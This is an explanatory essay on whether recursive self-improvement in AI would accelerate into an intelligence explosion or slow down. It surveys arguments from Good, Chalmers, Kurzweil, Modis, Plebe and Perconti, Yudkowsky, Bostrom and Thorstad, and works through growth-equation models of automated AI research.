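# The slowdown hypothesis: why growth in machine intelligence might decelerate rather than explode

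## What the slowdown hypothesis claims

The slowdown hypothesis is the claim that growth in machine intelligence will decelerate even when machines do the work of improving machines. It is a reply to an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than people and could build a machine better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

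Supporters of the slowdown hypothesis, which Plebe and Perconti named in a 2012 chapter, can accept that machines will become better designers than people, and even that every machine will build a better successor. But they deny that better designers must bring ever faster progress. Even if each machine is better than the last, progress can speed up, hold steady or slow down, and Good's premises don't determine which will happen.

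In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises and identifies the assumption it most depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, the explosion follows by mathematical induction, but otherwise the gains may shrink. In his example, a 10 percent improvement yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, with every machine more intelligent than its designer, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

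Chalmers nevertheless found the thesis plausible because, even among people, fairly small differences in design ability seem to produce enormous differences in results. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This example is good evidence of how much a gifted designer can add at one moment, but weaker evidence of what a sequence of increasingly able designers would add. To test the thesis, we would want to know what a second designer, as far ahead of Turing as Turing was of everyone else, would have added once the computer existed.

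### The self-improvement loop

Good described one machine designing the next. Recent work divides this process into steps, which makes it easier to see where it could slow down.

AI systems do part of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data as examples. Research produces better ways to build and train models, which raise algorithmic efficiency. This efficiency is the inverse of the compute, or computing power, needed to reach a given level of AI performance. When it rises, a developer can use the same chips to run more copies of a model or train a more capable one. These systems then contribute to further research, creating a feedback loop.

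*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this the core feedback loop. It also reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700. People did most of that work, so the figure doesn't measure the loop itself, but it shows that efficiency, the quantity in the middle of the loop, can change a great deal in a few years.

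The whole process is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that doesn't imply any particular speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of such loops, applies it to cases where people still do almost all the work and to cases where the gains quickly die out. Both sides of the dispute can accept that the loop exists. They disagree about how strong it is and whether it stays strong.

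Economists measure how strongly an output depends on an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input changes by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a bakery takes on 1 percent more bakers and bakes 0.6 percent more loaves, the elasticity of loaves to bakers is 0.6. If the bakery has only one oven, each further baker adds fewer loaves than the one before, and the elasticity eventually falls close to zero. The oven is a bottleneck because other inputs replace it poorly, so its scarcity limits the whole bakery. AI research can hit a similar bottleneck if, for example, chips for experiments run short while the supply of artificial researchers keeps growing.

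Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. For example, links with elasticities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 make a loop with a strength of about 0.08.

The next question is whether AI progress would accelerate if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing. If the growth rate would still rise as the technology improved, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Holding these inputs fixed matters because AI companies have been adding staff and chips rapidly, and those additions can produce very fast progress even if AI contributes little to its own improvement.

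### Level, gain and growth rate

Much of the confusion about slowdowns comes from mixing up three quantities. The example below uses invented numbers for an AI system whose capability starts at 100.

| Year | Level at start of year | Gain during year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 210 | 70 | 33% |
| 4 | 280 | 80 | 29% |
| 5 | 360 | 90 | 25% |

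By the end of the fifth year the level is 450, more than four times what it was at the start. The yearly gain has risen every year, but the growth rate has halved. An observer could therefore correctly report either that progress is accelerating, based on the gains, or that it is slowing down, based on the growth rate.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the same distinction between absolute growth (the gain) and relative growth (the percentage). The slowdown hypothesis concerns relative growth. The distinction matters much more over long periods than over five years. If the gain in the table keeps rising by 10 a year, the system will need about 137 years to reach a thousand times its starting level. At a constant 50 percent a year, it would need a little over 17 years.

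The path in the table shows sub-exponential growth, in which the growth rate falls as the level rises. In exponential growth the rate stays constant, so the level doubles at regular intervals. In super-exponential growth the rate rises. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a capability that grows 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after.

Singular growth is more extreme still, because its equation would pass every finite level before some fixed date. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent a month, continued in the same pattern, becomes absurdly fast, but the level is still finite at every date. In the simplest growth equation, all super-exponential growth is singular, and *The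 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes the habit of treating the two as the same to that equation.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chalmers uses the phrase for Good's mechanism whether or not anything diverges. In the wider sense, an intelligence explosion is a process in which improved AI speeds up its own further improvement, so that the growth rate keeps rising. This sense is more useful for the dispute over the slowdown hypothesis, because refuting only the narrow version would leave Good's argument almost untouched.

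### Four claims under one name

At least four claims pass for the slowdown hypothesis, and they differ a good deal in how much they assert.

The weakest claim is that there will be no singular growth, meaning growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Hardly anyone disagrees. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which is largely about singular growth, expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers use such equations because they may fit part of the path well, and they expect the equations to stop fitting before the date when the predicted value becomes infinite. So even a sound argument that infinite intelligence is impossible does not support the slowdown hypothesis against its actual opponents.

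Another claim is that capability will level off. This is a stronger claim than a falling growth rate, since the system in the table slows down for ever but never stops improving. Most people who expect an explosion also accept that there is a ceiling somewhere. Chalmers assumes that physics imposes limits, but adds that human brains are probably nowhere near them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several places where a ceiling might sit, from the limits of intelligence as such down to the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. The height of the ceiling matters because one a million times above the human level would leave room for everything Good described.

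The slowdown hypothesis proper is the claim that the growth rate of machine intelligence will fall. Without a date or a level, this claim is too weak. Growth slows towards zero as it approaches a ceiling, so everyone who accepts a ceiling already accepts that the growth rate will fall one day. To disagree with Good, the hypothesis must add that the fall begins early, before self-improving machines have left people far behind.

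The remaining claim is that growth may accelerate for a while without sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely and describe two ways they could end. One is that AI may speed up work on one part of a training system but not on another that is just as necessary. Once the improved part needs few resources, the other part uses nearly all of them, and further progress on the improved part makes little difference. The other way is that the part AI improves may have little room left for improvement. For example, if the low-level programs that run on the chips are already 50 percent efficient, their efficiency can at most double.

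World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century its growth rate was also rising. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and that no record of rapid growth so far can establish that it will. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a population can stop accelerating for reasons, such as people choosing smaller families, that have no obvious counterpart in software.

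Both camps can claim a temporary acceleration as support, so its size matters much more than the fact that it ends. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a path with four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then the growth rate climbs as machines take over and each round of improvement gets shorter. Growth next settles at a much faster exponential, and finally capability levels off. The acceleration ends and capability reaches a ceiling, as a believer in slowdown would predict. But Good would still be right about everything people care about if machines went from the human level to a thousand times beyond it during the middle phases, and wrong if they improved only threefold.

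A one-time speed-up is a separate case. Suppose AI made all AI research run ten times as fast and the multiple then stayed at ten. Each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers fast enough to be dangerous. But the growth curve would keep its shape, compressed into a tenth of the time, so progress that was already slowing down would continue to slow. Someone can therefore accept the slowdown hypothesis and still expect the next few years to be alarming.

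### Chosen slowdowns and doubts about human-level machines

AI progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, under which developers would show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

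None of this is evidence for the slowdown hypothesis, which concerns what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed development. If anything, the pauses suggest that companies expect growth to continue, since they would have little reason to limit a process they expected to fade by itself. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the near-term limits on progress will be "around monitorability and alignment", that is, how well developers can watch and steer their models. The pauses do make the hypothesis harder to test, because a dip in measured growth during late 2026 could come from a weakening feedback loop or from a company's decision to pause.

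Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was a lack of will or a deliberate ban, ahead of diminishing returns. He admits that a shortage of resources might be either an outside circumstance that stops systems from using this capacity or a sign that they never had it. Supporters of the slowdown hypothesis include shortages of chips or energy in their argument, since they hold that scarce inputs are among the things that weaken the loop.

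A much older line of scepticism holds that machines cannot match people at all. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds exceed any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer can reproduce human thought. The slowdown hypothesis does not depend on these arguments. Thorstad, a critic of the intelligence explosion, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the assumptions about growth. The argument for an explosion need not assume human-level machines either, because, as Chalmers points out, a self-improving process could in principle begin from a system well below that level if the system were good enough at making better systems.

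## Accelerating returns and the first arguments against them

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for acceleration after Good's, and it doesn't depend on a machine that can redesign itself. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Kurzweil argues that progress keeps getting faster because people use the most capable methods of one stage to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He also describes a second feedback, in which people spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

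Kurzweil's main evidence is the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The time this speed took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by about 2000.

A small model in the essay shows where that rise comes from. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power (dW/dt = c₂V). Then dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. To get a rising rate, Kurzweil adds spending, N, to the second equation, making it dW/dt = c₂NV, and assumes that N grows exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge is then c₁c₂N, which rises with spending.

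So if spending stays fixed, Kurzweil's feedback loop produces a constant growth rate and no self-sustaining acceleration. His equations don't include any effect of better computers on spending. He could argue that better computers attract more of it, but spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever. Even the constant rate depends on the generous assumption that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. Most people who argue for a slowdown dispute that assumption in some form.

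### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued against the idea of accelerating returns in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They used the term "complexity brake" for the tendency of science to get harder as it goes deeper, requiring ever more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their main example is the brain. *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrast it with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. Evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, so understanding one structure may help little with the next.

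AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would require a massive acceleration of science, and Allen saw no sign of one.

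In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He has said that he wrote the book partly to answer the charges that the brain is too complicated to copy and that software lags behind hardware. On software, he cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The gain is striking, but it comes from a single well-defined kind of problem, and a planning algorithm can improve enormously without becoming more like a mind.

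AI developers mostly built from scratch. They trained large, general-purpose networks on data and got capable systems without first working out what each part of the brain does. Allen may have been right about neuroscience, but the brake he described didn't slow AI. To apply to AI, his argument would have to be that each gain in performance takes AI researchers more specialists and more effort than the last. This can be measured, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have done for other fields.

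### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to the extrapolation itself. His chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a volume that prints replies after many of its essays, argues that natural growth never stays exponential. What looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still remaining. Rabbits in a fenced field follow it. At first more rabbits means more breeding, and later the grass runs short. The formula is

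X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint it reduces to a pure exponential. If the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it started out as is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p).

| Share of ceiling reached | Ceiling as multiple of present level | Exponential lies above S-curve by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
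| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 5% | 20 | 5% |
| 13% | 7.7 | 15% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |

This is why early data can't tell the two apart. If measurements scatter by 5 percent around the trend, a ceiling 100 times the present level and a ceiling a million times the present level fit them equally well. In practice the problem is worse than in the table, because an analyst who fits an exponential will adjust its slope to the data and absorb part of the gap. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does. Only after that did the two separate clearly, at around 20 percent of the eventual ceiling he estimated. (Shale drilling has since lifted annual output to record highs, which the flattening end of his curve didn't allow for.)

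The same table limits what Modis can conclude. Early data don't show whether growth will continue or soon stop, so he needs a separate argument for a nearby ceiling. He argues that a process can't have a serious impact on society before it has reached about a tenth of its potential, just as a tree seedling below a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. From this and a few fitted curves, he infers that any trend already transforming society can grow by at most a further factor of about 14. Computing is a clear counterexample. Computers were already changing banking, science and warfare in the early 1970s, and by Thorstad's count the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold over the next fifty years.

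Kurzweil replied in print that he had never denied S-curves. He argued that each way of building computers follows an S-curve until it reaches its limit, and then another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The measure he considered important, calculations per second per dollar, keeps growing through these changes. He also objected that much of Modis's evidence, including car deaths, AIDS cases and GDP, had nothing to do with information technology. He accepted that physics sets an ultimate limit but put it trillions of times above the level at the time.

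Modis had anticipated the point about successive curves. He argues that they sit inside a larger S-curve, which also saturates, and that saturation can be detected in advance because the smaller curves get shorter as the larger one nears its ceiling. Windows Vista lasted 57 percent as long as Windows XP, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53 percent as long, which on his scale meant that Windows technology was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted. But the smaller curves are also short at the beginning of the larger one, so a cycle 41 percent as long as the longest fits a process that is either 20 or 80 percent complete. Kurzweil had noticed the same kind of shortening, with the time between major technological changes halving every decade, and took it as proof of acceleration.

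Modis had collected 302 turning points since the Big Bang from more than a dozen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, and Kurzweil used the collection for a central graph in his 2005 book. An exponential fitted to these data predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. Modis's S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Infinite change did not occur, so that exponential was wrong. This only weakly supports the S-curve, because both fits depend on subjective choices about which events count, and one of the timelines consisted of Modis's own guesses.

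### Plebe and Perconti's chapter

Modis's argument would apply to any growing quantity. In their chapter in the same volume, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, the cognitive scientists at the University of Messina who named the slowdown hypothesis, look for a cause in intelligence itself. They find none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling and think that people may well build it. But they question the pace because, they argue, whenever researchers simulate one part of intelligence, they discover other parts that nobody had counted.

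Their model treats intelligence as a collection of separate processes, such as detecting edges or recognising faces. A machine's performance on each one runs from 0 (absolutely dull) to 1 (fully intelligent), and D is the sum of the shortfalls from 1. Research steadily shrinks every shortfall, but every T years a fraction φ of the processes each give rise to a new one, which starts with its full shortfall. The formula multiplies the number of processes by 2φ each time. In one of their examples T is five years and φ is 0.6, so the number of processes grows by 20 percent every five years, from 1 to about 38 in a century. D therefore rises, although one might have expected it to fall to zero.

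That result comes almost entirely from the assumption that the processes multiply exponentially. In the long run D grows as fast as they do, and faster research on each process lowers the curve but doesn't change its direction.

Plebe and Perconti see that this is too pessimistic and offer a second version, in which later discoveries matter less and fewer processes spawn new ones as time passes. The i-th process gets a weight of 1/i^β, so with β at 0.9, the hundredth counts about a sixty-third as much as the first. D now stays at around 1 for the whole century. Their two examples set β at 0.9 and 0.8, but with β above 1, the later processes add so little that D eventually falls to zero, even though the number of processes never stops growing. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly newly discovered obstacles lose importance, and Plebe and Perconti have no measurement of this.

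Another difficulty is that D measures the distance between machines and the parts of intelligence that researchers know about, so discovering a new part raises D even though no machine has become worse. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that D isn't an absolute measure. But the slowdown hypothesis is about the growth of machine intelligence, which can be fast even while researchers keep finding out how much is left to do.

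Plebe and Perconti's historical evidence was reasonable in 2012. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex in 1959, their discovery seemed a first step towards artificial vision as good as a person's. But it covered only a small and simple part of how the brain processes an image, and Plebe and Perconti chart thirteen visual processes that later researchers had to simulate. In language, Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network learned some grammar with a vocabulary of a few words, and according to them no model in the following twenty years had achieved comparable results. They also wrote that no artificial system could design new algorithms.

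The claims about language and algorithms no longer hold. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and AI systems devise algorithms that are new to their human users. The pattern broke because one general method, training large networks on large amounts of data, improved vision, language and much else at the same time, whereas in the model every process is a separate research job. Plebe and Perconti considered this possibility, and mentioned early neural networks as an idea that had helped many fields at once, but they expected the interactions between processes to make the slowdown worse.

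### Yudkowsky's reply from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects an intelligence explosion, wrote the printed reply to the chapter. He argues that diminishing returns to intelligence, though easy to postulate, are hard to fit to history. Brains first appeared more than 500 million years ago, and *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of early humans, about four million years ago. The step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took less than a hundredth as long as the step before it, when it should have taken longer if every step up in intelligence were much harder than the last. Yudkowsky adds that hominid brains grew only fourfold, and that it would be odd to call the results meagre.

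Yudkowsky then considers what happens when AI designs AI. Evolution's results came faster over time even though the outside pressure it applied stayed roughly constant. With AI designing AI, the output also becomes the input, as in a nuclear pile where each neutron releases slightly more than one other. He argues that this process would die out only if returns fell very sharply just after machines passed the human level, and he sees no reason why they should.

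He is right about an important gap in the chapter. In Plebe and Perconti's equations, performance depends only on the passage of time, so machines that do research have no effect on it. His evidence from evolution is much less secure. Nobody has shown that the pressure for intelligence was constant. Most animals with brains were never under strong pressure to become cleverer, and human ancestors may have come under unusual pressure, for instance from living in large groups. In that case evolution sped up because the pressure rose, and the speed-up is not evidence about returns either way. There is also a selection effect, because any species able to study this history will belong to a lineage in which intelligence grew unusually far. And most of what separates modern life from the Stone Age came in the last ten thousand years, from accumulated knowledge and larger populations, without any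 growth in the brain.

Evolution is also a poor guide to research because it made brains by blind variation, with no designer to use up the easy ideas first. But it does provide modest evidence against the view that machines will stall just above human level, since it reached human intelligence by modifying an ape's brain and there is no sign of a limit at that level.

The claim that a slowdown would require a sharp turn fails for a different reason. It assumes that technology, like evolution, has had constant inputs so far, but the number of researchers has grown enormously. Thorstad, citing Bloom and colleagues, reports that each doubling of chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Returns may have been declining for decades while growing effort hid the decline. If so, growth could slow without a sudden turn at the human level, as long as returns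 keep declining at a rate that AI's own contribution fails to outweigh.

The loop may also be less new than Yudkowsky thinks. *When Machines Improve Machines* reports the software engineer Ramez Naam's argument that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it. Chip designers have depended on computers for decades, and growth has been fast but not explosive. But people have always been part of that loop, and a loop without them could run at a different speed.

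### Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad

Chalmers's argument of 2010 is more careful than Good's because it separates the steps:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines of at least human-level intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

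It follows that there will be AI++, unless a defeater intervenes. The second premise depends on whether the method that produced AI can be improved further. Chalmers places Good's explosion in the third premise, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one. This process reaches AI++ only if the gains in intelligence don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, which the proportionality thesis guarantees.

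Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's defence of that thesis, which compares Turing with an average person. The first is that the comparison comes from a single moment, and the most favourable one, when computing had just begun and all the easy discoveries were still available. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many people of Turing's day may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers allows that the argument could use another capacity, such as design ability itself. Thorstad answers that the early computers had no design ability to pass on. That was true of Turing's machines, but AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so a test of proportionality should use them instead of Turing.

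Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the returns a variable. As Thorstad sets it out, the formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, with better effort counting for more. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the relative growth rate rises with I, and I becomes infinite in finite time.

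Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance is partly historical. If capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, later units of capacity must have taken less effort, because each doubling adds more capacity than the one before. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold rise in chip research, and that transistor counts are a bad measure of intelligence, which he thinks has grown much more slowly. He concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

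The rise in effort doesn't support that conclusion. With a doubling every two years, the doubling of 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as the doubling of 1971, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistors stood for intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8, and Bostrom's equation would still reach infinity in a finite time. Thorstad measures effort per percentage gain, while the formula needs effort per unit gained. His point about transistors and intelligence is the stronger objection. If every doubling of hardware adds only one fixed step of intelligence, then eighteen times the effort produced the same step, and recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold. The dispute over Bostrom's formula is therefore largely about how to measure intelligence.

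Bostrom also lists ways improvement might become easy. Programmers could quickly simplify the first working emulation of a human brain, give a system the whole Library of Congress to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts all of these as plausible improvements but denies that they would continue long enough to produce an explosion. He treats Bostrom's further suggestion, that a single missing software insight could be enough, as a hope without evidence.

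Before these replies to Chalmers and Bostrom, Thorstad makes five general arguments: claims of extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical limits rule out some routes to further growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He is arguing against an explosion that makes machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he considers weaker claims about AI and economic growth worth serious consideration. His argument therefore leaves room for considerable acceleration. In his own example of a bottleneck, speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can still make the whole algorithm up to ten times faster.

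Defenders of an intelligence explosion have their best reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad himself notes that models by Tom Davidson and David Roodman already include falling research productivity. Modellers who expect explosive growth can grant that each discovery takes more effort than the last, so long as the supply of artificial researchers grows faster than the effort required. Thorstad answers that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But a small increase in the number and ability of the researchers also becomes very large when it compounds.

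## When the self-improvement loop fades and when it runs away

Most recent work on intelligence explosions uses some version of an existing economic model, which compares growth in the number of researchers with growth in the effort each discovery takes.

### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the speed at which it improves depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = k A^p

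Here dA/dt is the gain in A per unit of time, k sets the overall pace, and p determines how strongly the level affects the gain. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k A^(p − 1). This falls as A rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1. Starting from a level A₀, the solutions are:

- **p below 1:** A(t) = [A₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))
- **p equal to 1:** A(t) = A₀ e^(kt)
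- **p above 1:** A(t) = [A₀^(1 − p) − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1))

The first solution grows as a power of time. It is a straight line when p is 0 and quadratic when p is 0.5, and it eventually grows as the fifth power of time when p is 0.8. The second solution grows exponentially. In the third, the bracket shrinks to zero at t* = 1/((p − 1) k A₀^(p − 1)), so the solution becomes infinite at that finite time.

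The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(1 − p), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before.

### From human researchers to AI labour

The economist Charles Jones published an equation for research in 1995 that leads to a value for p. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents it, the equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a team of fixed size, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls whenever A rises. If β is 0.7, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 38 percent. Jones's explanation for why technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially was that the population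 had grown exponentially too.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute available for running it, C, times its efficiency:

L = C × A

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation and holding C fixed gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ > β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

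The threshold is at r = 1 because of how many researchers it takes to sustain growth. To keep the growth rate constant while A doubles, the number of researchers has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the loop supplies a factor of exactly 2. That isn't enough if r is below 1, so growth slows down, and it's more than enough if r is above 1, so growth speeds up.

Forethought illustrates the same threshold with artificial researchers that each write one paper a month. The chips can run only one researcher at first, but its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two after two months. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research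 gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers.

Researchers can estimate the ratio r from the record of human research, before machines do any of the work, although the estimates so far are very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) integrates Jones's equation and shows that A^β grows with cumulative research, after an allowance for duplication. If research effort has grown steadily for a long time, r is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

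The literature uses the letter r for two different quantities. Forethought uses it for the returns to research, λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent called p here. Both have a threshold of 1, so it is easy to miss when they are confused. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation between them, which in the notation used here is p − 1 = β(r − 1). The two quantities are always on the same side of 1, but they are equal only if β is 1 or both are 1.

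### Two loops without people

Two hypothetical loops differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find. In both, machines do all the research, compute is fixed, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

In the first case, β is 0.7, so p is 0.8 and r is about 0.71. Keeping up the pace would require 2.6 times as many researchers for every doubling of efficiency, but the loop only doubles them, so each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the last. The second takes 6.9 months and the tenth almost 21.

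In the second case, β is 0.4, so p is 1.1 and r is 1.25. Keeping up the pace takes only 1.7 times as many researchers. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. The doubling times form a geometric series, so infinitely many of them fit into 6/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months, or about seven and a half years.

The table adds the borderline case and a set of exponents from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which averages estimates from three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes six months in every row so that the rows can be compared.

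| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain | Growth rate by then | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 10 years | a quarter | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same time | 5 years | unchanged | never |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 7% less time | 3.7 years | doubled | 7.5 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 24% less time | 2 years | 15 times | 2.1 years |

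In the first row, no people remain in the process and each generation is more efficient than the last, yet progress slows from the start. This is a counterexample to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, so full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Automation still helps a great deal. With the same β, a human team of fixed size would eventually raise efficiency only in proportion to about the 1.4th power of time, whereas the automated loop raises it in proportion to the fifth power.

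The third row is a caution to the other side, because it shows that acceleration can be gradual. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate has only doubled. For the growth rate to reach ten times its starting value, efficiency would have to rise ten-billion-fold, and it's doubtful that software has that much room for improvement. If the ceiling on efficiency were ten thousand times the starting level, the growth rate could never exceed about two and a half times its initial value. The acceleration would be self-sustaining for most of the way, but it would look a lot like ordinary fast progress. Acceleration is even slower nearer the threshold. With β at 0.49, the equation still has a singularity, but it is 72 years away.

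Chan and colleagues' own calculation shows a much faster acceleration. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, when five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. Much of that speed comes from their value for λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast. Jones introduced λ to represent duplicated research, which would put it at 1 or below. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.5, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly four years instead of 17 months, and efficiency has to rise about fifteen-million-fold instead of a few hundredfold. So r determines whether the loop accelerates, but we also need λ to estimate how fast.

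The date from such a calculation also depends on what "doubling time" means. Li and colleagues, using the same exponents, put the singularity at 19 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the singularity comes at 16.65 months, because growth speeds up during the first doubling.

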